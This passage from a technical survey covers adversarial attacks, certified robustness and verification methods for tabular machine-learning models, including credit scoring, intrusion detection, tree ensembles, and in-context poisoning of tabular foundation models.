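Cost has to mean the cost of making a false statement, because an applicant who really pays off two loans has become a better risk, and the decision perhaps should change. Cost also doesn't apply to honest mistakes, since a clerk who types $84,000 instead of $48,000 spends nothing to do so.

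### Which rules a solver can encode

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, distinguish fixed fields, limits on single fields and relationships between fields. Later versions of their work also list each field's type as a constraint. How hard these rules are for a verifier depends on their mathematical form:

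| Rule | Example | What a solver needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed value or limit | Age stays at 34 | Linear constraints |
| Linear relationship | Open accounts can't exceed total accounts | Linear constraints |
| Whole number or category | Four loans; married | Integer variables, or one case per value |
| If-then rule | A web address that contains "http" also contains a slash | A variable that is 0 or 1 |
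| Product or ratio | Average debt × loans = total debt | One case per value of a factor, or a relaxation |
| Power | Monthly instalment of a loan | Fixed rate and term, or bounds on the curve |

For the if-then rule, let a be the number of times "http" occurs, at most 10, and b the number of slashes. The constraints a ≤ 10z and b ≥ z express the rule, where z is either 0 or 1. A purely linear solver has to let z take any value from 0 to 1, which weakens the rule to b ≥ a/10. For an address with one "http", b then only has to be at least 0.1 instead of 1. Every real address still satisfies the weaker rule, so proofs remain valid.

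The ratio becomes linear once the number of loans is fixed. With 3, 4 or 5 loans, the debt is 3, 4 or 5 times the average, so the verifier solves three linear problems. It could instead enclose the product of the number of loans and the average between planes, as verifiers do for attention scores. For an average between $2,200 and $4,333, the debt could then differ from that product by up to about $1,070.

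The instalment I on a loan L with monthly interest rate R and a term of T months is

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

At 1% interest a month, the instalment on a $10,000 loan is $332 a month over 36 months and $222 over 60. If the lender fixes the rate and offers only these two terms, the instalment is a fixed multiple of the loan amount for each term. If the rate can vary too, the instalment is a curved surface over loan amount and rate, and the verifier needs bounds on that surface.

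The simplest approach is often to compute the dependent fields in a layer added in front of the network, like the one Fink and colleagues used for normalisation at CERN. The verifier then varies only the fields an applicant supplies. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) describes a further safeguard, a monitoring system that quarantines and rejects any record that breaks a rule. If such a check runs before the network, a certificate need not cover the rejected records.

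### Attacks that produce possible records

Most research on these rules has studied attacks rather than proofs. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes early methods that each handled different rules, so some produced fully realistic altered records and others only loosely realistic ones.

The 2021 experiments showed why image attacks were inadequate. A standard gradient attack changed a credit-scoring network's decision on 22.2% of records and a botnet detector's decision on all of them, but none of the altered records was possible. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, repaired 2.4% of the credit records and all the botnet records, but the networks classified every repaired record correctly. A genetic search that included the rules from the start succeeded on 97.5% of the credit records and all the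 botnet records.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, combined this search with a gradient attack called CAPGD, which turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys it. For a rule a ≤ b the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a formula it is the absolute difference between the two sides. Each step moves the record in the direction that increases the network's error and reduces the penalties, then recalculates dependent fields such as the average debt. The recalculation made a difference only on the credit data.

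CAPGD takes seconds but often fails. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and passes the records on which it fails to the slower genetic search, which mixes and mutates a population of altered records. For a credit-scoring Transformer with an ordinary accuracy of 69.5%, robust accuracy was 27.1% under CAPGD alone, 10.7% under the search alone, and 7.9% under CAA.

### TabularBench

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy then used CAA to compare more than 200 neural networks in *TabularBench* (2024). They found only five public datasets that met their criteria, which included real data and known relationships between fields.

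| Dataset | Task | Features | Rules | Kind of rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCLD | Credit scoring | 28 | 9 | Mostly non-linear |
| CTU | Botnet detection | 756 | 360 | Mostly linear |
| Malware | Malware detection | 24,222 | 7 | Linear and non-linear |
| URL | Phishing detection | 63 | 14 | Half linear, half if-then |
| WIDS | Survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 | Linear |

*TabularBench* calls all 14 phishing rules linear in its main text, but its appendix lists seven of them as if-then rules, which a linear solver can't encode exactly.

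The next table compares an attack that ignores the rules with one that follows them. The attacks change only records from one class, such as rejected loans or phishing addresses, and the accuracies cover only that class. RLN, STG and TabNet are neural network designs for tabular data.

| Task and network | No attack | Attack ignores rules | Attack follows rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
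| Credit, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Botnet, STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |

The benchmark counts an impossible record as a failed attack, so an attack that ignores the rules makes a fragile network look robust. Altering the padded zeros had the same effect at CERN. A developer who relied on the middle column would see no reason to prefer STG to RLN for credit scoring.

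Training on attacked records often raised robust accuracy. For RLN on the credit data, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 63.0%, while accuracy over both classes fell only from 64.1% to 62.8%. But robust accuracy for a single class can be misleading. One TabNet model scored 100% on the credit data by rejecting every application, and its accuracy over both classes was 20.1%.

Some of these upper estimates are far too high. RLN's measured robust accuracy on the botnet data was 94.0% when the genetic search ran for 100 rounds, below 40% with 200, and zero with 1,000. For STG on the credit data, measured robust accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.9% when the permitted distance increased from 1 to 5. True robust accuracy can't rise with distance, because the larger distance allows every change the smaller one does, so the attack must have missed many errors at distance 5.

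The distance is still the Euclidean one used for images, normally with a limit of 0.5. If every field runs from 0 to 1, this lets one field move by half its range or 25 fields by a tenth. Changing one category under plain one-hot encoding moves the record 1.41, which exceeds the limit. Simonetto and colleagues chose this distance because nobody had compared the alternatives with human judgement. A credit application needs both realistic costs and a way to handle fields that depend on each other. Kireev and colleagues' studies have the opposite gap to Simonetto's, since they use realistic costs but in 2022 deliberately avoided dependent fields.

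Later work has mostly extended the attacks. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies CAPGD and CAA to models pretrained on many tables. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes the rules as general inequalities and looks for the smallest Euclidean change that satisfies them and causes an error.

### Robust embeddings

Many tabular models are decision trees, which have no gradients to guide training against attacks. In 2023, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues developed a defence for such models that replaces each category with an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. A neural network learns these vectors while an attacker changes categories within a fixed budget, so categories that can be exchanged using little of the budget tend to get similar vectors. The method then merges nearby vectors and trains ordinary trees on the result.

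During training, the simulated attacker can use mixtures of categories. If a stolen payment card costs $20 and the budget is $10, a real attacker can't change the card, but the simulated one can replace half of it with another. The set of allowed records is larger than necessary, though before the budget applies, it is the smallest convex set that contains all the one-hot vectors. The researchers' earlier method allowed even more impossible points and gave worse accuracy with and without attacks.

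The table gives accuracy before and after an attack on two kinds of tree model. The researchers balanced the classes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Data and budget | Model | Ordinary trees | With robust embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online payments, $10 | Random forest | 83.6% → 48.0% | 81.0% → 81.0% |
| Online payments, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2% → 53.9% | 79.3% → 78.5% |
| Bank applications, $1 | Random forest | 72.3% → 42.8% | 65.8% → 65.8% |
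| Bank applications, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1% → 49.2% | 68.1% → 67.5% |
| Card purchases, $100 | Random forest | 78.0% → 55.2% | 73.4% → 66.7% |
| Card purchases, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1% → 69.9% | 79.6% → 72.5% |

The defence worked best on online payments, where it lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly. For LightGBM on card purchases, ordinary accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points and accuracy under attack rose by only 2.6. The $1 budget for bank applications is too small to buy a fake pay slip, so those results provide no evidence about false incomes.

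In two of the random forest tests, the attack didn't lower accuracy at all, though these results are not certificates. Merging may explain this: if every value available to an attacker has the same merged vector as the original, the trees' input stays the same, and so does their prediction. Checking this for each record would prove robustness for those that meet the condition, but the researchers did not report such a check.

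## Certificates for tabular models

The most direct way to certify a decision about a table record is to fix the categories, use an ordinary verifier for the numerical fields, and repeat the proof for every permitted combination of categories. The loan example needed twelve cases, one for each permitted combination of marital status and number of loans.

### Checking every combination

If the verifier is complete, so is this method. Its cost depends on the number of cases, which grows quickly. For a record with eight categorical fields of ten values each, the counts are:

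| Fields changed | Ways to choose the fields | New values for them | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 72 |
| 2 | 28 | 81 | 2,268 |
| 3 | 56 | 729 | 40,824 |

At one second per proof, covering all 43,165 combinations of up to three changes takes 12 hours for a single record. If all eight fields could change, there would be 100 million combinations and the proofs would take over three years. When no numerical field varies, proofs are unnecessary, because each combination is a complete record and running the network on all 43,165 quickly gives the exact answer.

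A verifier can often reduce the number of proofs by first allowing every mixture of categories for each pair of fields, meaning one-hot entries that are nonnegative and sum to 1. A proof for all mixtures also covers the real categories, so 28 proofs can replace 2,268. If a proof fails, the verifier must check that pair's combinations separately. The reduction therefore depends on how differently the network behaves on mixtures than on real categories.

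### Gaussian noise on one-hot vectors

Randomized smoothing avoids the enumeration, but Gaussian noise works poorly for categories. Changing one category moves a one-hot vector by √2, or about 1.41. With 1,000 samples and two labels, smoothing can certify a radius of at most 2.46 times the standard deviation of the noise, so covering one changed category requires a standard deviation of at least 0.58. In a field with ten values, that much noise puts the largest entry in the wrong position in about 40% of the noisy copies. Yet a certificate of this size requires practically all copies to get the same label, which a classifier could only achieve if it hardly used the field.

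### Exact smoothing for decision stumps

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presented the first joint certificates for numerical and categorical fields. Its models are averages of decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single test, such as whether income exceeds $40,000. The method adds noise only to the numerical fields and uses a worst-case calculation for the categorical ones.

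A loan model might average four values and approve the applicant if the average exceeds 0.5. Income contributes 0.9 if it is above its threshold and 0.3 otherwise. Debt contributes 0.8 if it is below its threshold and 0.2 otherwise. The applicant's housing contributes 0.7, which could fall to 0.2 with a different answer, and their job contributes 0.6, which could fall to zero. In this example, under noise, income has a 90% probability of staying above its threshold and debt has a 95% probability of staying below its threshold.

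| Noisy copy | Probability | Average | Average with worst job | Average with worst job and housing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income and debt both favourable | 85.5% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| Only debt favourable | 9.5% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Only income favourable | 4.5% | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Neither favourable | 0.5% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.175 |

The model approves 99.5% of the copies of the original record, which gives a certified radius of 2.58 times the noise. If one category may change, the worst case is a change of job, which lowers the average most. The model then approves 85.5% of the copies, and the radius falls to 1.06 times the noise. With two changes, the model approves none of the copies, so there is no certificate.

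Sampling is unnecessary because each stump reads only one field and the noise on different fields is independent. The number of possible outcomes still grows exponentially with the number of fields, so Horváth and colleagues round each stump's output to a grid, typically of 100 levels, and keep only the probability of each possible total, adding one field at a time. On an image task with over 500 stumps, certifying about 2,000 inputs took 1.2 seconds in total. Exact probabilities also remove the limit that a finite number of samples puts on the certified radius.

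Tests of the method used Adult, a set of census records with eight categorical fields, and a credit dataset with seven. The table shows certified accuracy, averaged over the two classes with equal weight. The radius is a Euclidean distance over all numerical fields.

| Changed categories | Adult, radius 0 | Adult, 0.5 | Adult, 1.0 | Credit, radius 0 | Credit, 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
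| 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 74.1% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% | 52.7% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 10.3% | 13.6% | 4.4% |

A model that gives everyone the same answer would score 50% in every cell of this table, since its decision never changes. Compared with that baseline, the certificates are useful for small changes to the numbers and at most one changed category on Adult. They are barely useful for any changed category on the credit data.

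Including the categories still raises the Adult model's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 14.5% to 48.7%, provided nobody alters them. The extra fields make the model less dependent on any one number.

The method can be extended to single decision trees but not to arbitrary ensembles of them. Horváth and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, because earlier work found tree ensembles much more sensitive to such changes than stumps.

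### Hybrid smoothing

For a neural network, the effect of one field usually depends on the others, so the stump calculation doesn't apply. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds Gaussian noise to the numbers and randomly replaces some categories with other valid ones. As in ordinary smoothing, the classifier can be any model.

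A certificate for the numeric features and one for the categorical features cannot simply be added together. Suppose marital status has four values, and the noise keeps the true value with probability 0.7 and switches to each of the others with probability 0.1. The model approves 95% of the noisy copies of a married applicant's loan application.

If only the numbers change, the standard formula gives a radius of 1.64σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise.

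If only the status changes, from married to single, the worst case depends on each copy's likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the altered record divided by its probability under the original. The ratio is 7 for copies that show "single", 1/7 for those that show "married", and 1 for the rest. The least robust classifier that fits the 95% rejects copies with the highest ratio, which here means half of those that show "single". After the change it still approves 0.1 (married) + 0.2 (the rest) + 0.35 (single) = 65% of copies, so the decision holds.

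If both may change, the worst classifier can choose which half to reject. It rejects the "single" copies whose numbers also point towards the altered record. For a numerical change of size r, the share of approved copies can then fall to about

0.3 + 0.7 · Φ(−r/σ),

which reaches 50% at r = 0.57σ. Allowing one change of status has cut the radius to about a third.

Delattre and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. The joint likelihood ratio is the discrete ratio multiplied by the Gaussian one. With categories alone, many copies share the same ratio, so the worst classifier had to reject an arbitrary half of a group. The Gaussian factor breaks these ties and puts the copies in a continuous order, so a single threshold separates the approved copies from the rejected ones. The procedure finds that threshold for each permitted change of categories and takes the lowest resulting probability.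 When few fields change, it can enumerate every combination. If the noise picks replacements uniformly and all fields have equally many values, the result depends only on how many fields changed, so one calculation covers all 2,268 combinations.

On Adult, the method certified over 30% of records up to radius 1.9 when no category could change. When two categories could change, it certified no records beyond radius 0.75.

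This test used a linear support vector machine, which doesn't need smoothing. A linear score falls by a fixed amount for each changed category and by at most ε times the length of the weight vector for the numerical fields. If the score is 2.0 above the threshold, the two worst category changes lower it by 0.6 and 0.5, and the weight vector has length 0.8, then the exact radius is (2.0 − 1.1)/0.8 = 1.13. Delattre and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. They designed the method mainly for safety filters that process text and an image together. It is not yet known how well it works for neural networks on tables.

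Horváth and colleagues still certified 21.5% on Adult at radius 1.0 with two changes. The models, noise levels and accuracy measures differ, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. A gap in this direction is plausible, though, because the stump method computes exactly how much each category can lower the score, while hybrid smoothing assumes the least favourable classifier that fits the observed probability.

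### Fairness proofs on census records

Deterministic verifiers can certify small networks on the same data. Tumlin and colleagues used FairNNV, part of NNV3, to check two properties of two networks on Adult. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. Individual fairness requires the same even when the other fields also vary within a radius ε. One network has two hidden layers with 16 and 8 neurons, and the other has a single layer with 50.

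| Radius for other fields | 24 neurons, certified | Time per record | 50 neurons, certified | Time per record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (sensitive attribute only) | 89% | 0.8 s | 87% | 0.7 s |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.9 s | 86% | 2.6 s |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.4 s | 82% | 10.1 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.2 s | 71% | 21.8 s |
| 0.07 | 50% | 3.4 s | 50% | 39.7 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.5 s | 27% | 98.7 s |

The first row is the most informative about fairness and the easiest to obtain. If the sensitive attribute has two values, running the network on both versions of the record shows whether the attribute changes the prediction, without a verifier. Tumlin and colleagues describe FairNNV's certificates as exact, which suggests that the attribute actually changes the prediction for most of the remaining 11% to 13% of people.

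The lower rows mix the effect of the sensitive attribute with the effect of the other fields. At a radius of 0.10, on the scale of the loan example, a person's income could vary by $20,000 and their age by seven years. A prediction may well change over that range for good reasons, even if the network ignores the sensitive attribute. A sharper test would compare the predictions for two people who differ only in the sensitive attribute, while their other fields vary together. This needs two linked copies of the network, as a proof of monotonicity does.

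For the larger network, verification takes 137 times as long in the last row as in the first, because the verifier has to split more neurons. A network with 50 hidden neurons is tiny compared with the models that companies use on tabular data.

### Malware and network traffic

Security classifiers have a clearer perturbation set than fairness tests, because an attacker controls only some features. Tumlin and colleagues describe a malware-detection benchmark in which attackers append harmless bytes to a program or modify sections of it that never run. Such limits are often one-sided, because adding bytes is easy but removing them may break the program. The NNV3 experiments don't include certified shares for this benchmark.

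*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sorts the features of a network connection into three groups according to how much control an attacker has over them. Attackers directly control the sizes and number of the packets they send, the ports, and the flags in packet headers. They influence overall timing statistics indirectly, and they can't set the other computer's responses. Li adds noise only to the features attackers directly control and certifies robustness to changes in those features alone. The classifiers are two language models with 8 billion parameters, LLaMA3 and Qwen3, which read each connection as text.

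Certified accuracy depends heavily on training with noise. Without it, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was 14% to 57% on the CIC-IDS-2018 and HIKARI-2021 datasets. With two noisy copies of each training example, it rose to 68% to 100%.

Li's main result is a lead of up to 72 percentage points over smoothing all features. But both methods there used a model trained with noise on the controllable features only, so the model had not been trained on the kind of noise that smoothing all features adds. The following table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.05 when each method uses a model trained with its own kind of noise.

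| Dataset and model | Controllable features, 2 noisy copies | All features, 2 copies | Controllable features, 4 copies | All features, 4 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 76% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 68% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 82% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 4% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
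| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 10% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

Restricting the noise to the controllable features helps in most rows, but not all. Where smoothing all features does better, it also gives the stronger guarantee, because a certificate for all features covers every change to the controllable ones.

A certificate must have a Euclidean radius of 0.05 × √14 = 0.187 to cover a change of 0.05 in all 14 controllable features of CIC-IDS-2018. At that radius, certified accuracy is 69% for LLaMA3 and 55% for Qwen3.

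The certificates cover few changes to flags and categories. A flag is either 0 or 1, so flipping it is a change of size 1. Li notes that an attacker with a budget of at most 0.15 can't flip a flag, and concludes that the certificate understates the true robustness. But if an attacker can set flags at will, the certificate doesn't cover the attack unless its radius is much larger. With noise of 1.0, Qwen3's median radius on HIKARI-2021 was 1.83, enough to cover flips of both flags in that dataset. Li also numbers the 66 possible network services in sequence, so a small radius covers a switch to a service with a nearby number but not to one further away. Li left out two other datasets that use one-hot encoding because it was unclear which features were controllable after encoding.

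A more serious gap is that the perturbation set holds the indirectly controllable features fixed. An attacker who sends more packets or delays them also changes the timing statistics of the whole connection. The resulting record then lies outside the perturbation set, just as a loan applicant with a different total debt does if the average debt is held fixed. Li correctly points out that dependencies among the controllable features only make the certificate more conservative. However, dependencies between them and the fixed features can leave real attacks uncovered. Recomputing the timing statistics from the altered packets would close this gap.

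Li also applied the method to two kinds of tree ensemble trained without noise. On RT-IoT2022, XGBoost reached a certified accuracy of 74%, about the same as the better language model after training with four noisy copies. Each certificate requires at least 200 runs of the classifier, which take very little compute for a tree ensemble but a great deal for a language model.

### Tree ensembles

Tree ensembles are the usual alternative to neural networks for tabular data, particularly in finance. A decision tree compares one field with a threshold at each split and returns the number stored at the leaf it reaches. Libraries such as XGBoost and LightGBM train many trees in sequence and add up their outputs.

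A single tree is easy to verify exactly. Each leaf corresponds to a box of records, so the verifier lists the leaves whose boxes overlap the perturbation set and checks their outputs. An ensemble is harder because the same record has to reach one leaf in every tree. Suppose an applicant earns $48,000, the income may be wrong by up to $5,000, and the lender approves if the sum of two trees is positive:

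- Tree 1 returns 2 if income is above $45,000, and −0.5 otherwise.
- Tree 2 returns −1 if income is above $50,000, and 1 otherwise.

Adding each tree's lowest value gives −1.5, so this simple bound fails. But no income is both below $45,000 and above $50,000. The two thresholds divide the permitted range into three parts:

| Income | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $43,000 to $45,000 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
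| $45,000 to $50,000 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $50,000 to $53,000 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

All three sums are positive, which proves the decision robust. No relaxation is needed, because the output is constant within each part. However, the number of parts multiplies across fields. With ten thresholds inside the permitted range of each of five fields, there are 11⁵, or about 161,000, parts.

Exact verification of tree ensembles is NP-hard in general, as it is for ReLU networks, but solvers for integer programming or logical constraints can still find exact answers for many ensembles. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) says that exact verification, though computationally intensive, is generally possible for state-of-the-art decision trees but not for state-of-the-art neural networks. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing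 exact methods can struggle with the largest ensembles even on powerful computers. Ensemble size probably explains most of the difference between these findings.

One solution is to train ensembles that are easy to verify. In a large-spread ensemble, any two thresholds on the same field in different trees are more than twice the permitted change apart. The thresholds of $45,000 and $50,000 would meet this condition for a change of $2,000 but not for $5,000. A permitted change to a field can then cross thresholds in at most one tree, so the trees' worst cases can all occur together, and adding them gives the ensemble's exact worst case.

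If each field has its own limit, this makes verification possible in polynomial time. If the fields share one budget, as under the ℓ2 norm, an attacker has to choose which trees to spend it on. That is a knapsack problem, and Calzavara and colleagues proved that it remains NP-hard. A fraudster's budget in dollars would create the same difficulty. Their algorithm for shared budgets is fast in practice, and verification was up to a hundred times faster than with existing tools on ordinary ensembles. An earlier paper, *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), covered ensembles in which each tree casts one vote. Polynomial time is enough for these even with a shared budget, because all votes count equally and the attacker can start with the trees that take the least of the budget to flip. Its large-spread ensembles were a little less accurate than ordinary ones and usually more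 robust.

Trees also allow proofs about all possible applicants instead of one record at a time. An ensemble is sensitive to an attribute if two records that differ only in that attribute can get clearly different outputs. Earlier tools searched for one such pair. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the input space is affected. The trees' thresholds divide the space into regions with constant output. The paper's tool, XCount, estimates how many of these regions have a counterpart that differs only in the attribute and has a clearly different output, within a stated error and with a stated confidence. On 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, XCount was about ten times faster than general counting tools.

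This measure is closer than the share of certified test records to what a regulator would want, because it doesn't depend on which people are in the test set. But it counts a region with no real applicants the same as one with thousands. Weighting each region by its number of applicants would make the result much easier to interpret.

### Pretrained models that read the training table

A new kind of tabular model makes the perturbation set much larger. TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables. The user gives the model a table of labelled rows, called the context, and a new row, and the model predicts the new row's label without further training. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabPFN as treating the entire dataset as the input. An error in any row of the context can therefore change the prediction.

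Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how easily this happens. The attack replaces one to five random context rows with exact copies of the row to be predicted, but with the wrong label. The tests covered predictions that were correct before the attack, using 30 datasets with numerical fields and contexts of up to 2,400 rows. The table shows how many of these predictions became wrong after one copy.

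| Model | Predictions changed by one copy |
| --- | --- |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 65% |
| TabICLv2 | 53% |
| Random forest | 98.7% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

Three copies with the wrong label changed almost all predictions of the two pretrained models. Copies with the correct label changed only one prediction in the whole study, so the wrong label caused the effect. Accuracy on other rows hardly changed, so an operator who monitors only overall performance would notice nothing.

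TabPFN's last step is a weighted vote over the labels of the context rows, so the weights show how the attack works. When one copy changed the prediction, it received 31% of the weight on average, which isn't enough to decide the vote alone. But the share of genuine rows with the wrong label also rose to 45%, about four times its usual level.

The models trained on the same poisoned table were vulnerable too, so poor robustness to such rows isn't specific to pretrained models. But a model trained on the table is fixed until someone retrains it, while a pretrained one may read a live database for each prediction, and an attacker can delete the false row after the prediction.

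*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that TabPFN's performance stayed high when more of the labels were wrong. The two results are compatible because scattered errors partly cancel out and rarely coincide with the row in question. As with the fuel-injection sensor, tests with random noise reveal little about the worst case.

It is also unclear whether a prediction should resist such a row. If an identical case really had the other outcome, that should affect a good model's prediction. One correctly labelled copy of the case fixed 84% of TabPFN's wrong predictions and 79% of TabICL's. A certificate that no single row can change the prediction would also rule out these corrections.

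There appears to be no published certificate for TabPFN or TabICL that covers changes to either the new row or the context. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested a defence that gradually replaces context rows with attacked examples, but measured only how well it resisted attacks.

Certifying changes to the new row should be the easier of the two. The context rows in both models attend only to each other, so if the context is fixed, their keys and values are constants that can be computed once. The attention scores are then linear in the new row's query vector, which removes the products of uncertain numbers that make attention hard to bound in forecasters. For given score ranges, the exact worst case of TabPFN's final vote is also easy to find, as it is for any softmax average. Loose bounds could still build up over the model's 24 attention blocks, which smoothing the new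 row would avoid.

If the context can change too, a deterministic verifier has to bound the attention among all the context's rows. For 2,400 rows, that means 5.76 million scores per attention head in each block. If only the labels can be wrong, enumeration is feasible for one wrong label, which takes 2,400 runs, but two take 2.9 million and three take 2.3 billion. These counts exclude rows whose other fields are also false, as in Alparslan's attack.

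A simple vote could give a certificate even for that attack. Suppose a user divides the 2,400 rows by position into 24 parts of 100, runs the model on each part, and takes the majority prediction. Replacing one row affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If the vote is 20 to 4 to approve a loan, replacing seven rows can at worst make it 13 to 11, so the decision stands whatever those rows contain. The proof holds for any model. However, each prediction uses 100 rows instead of 2,400, which would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.
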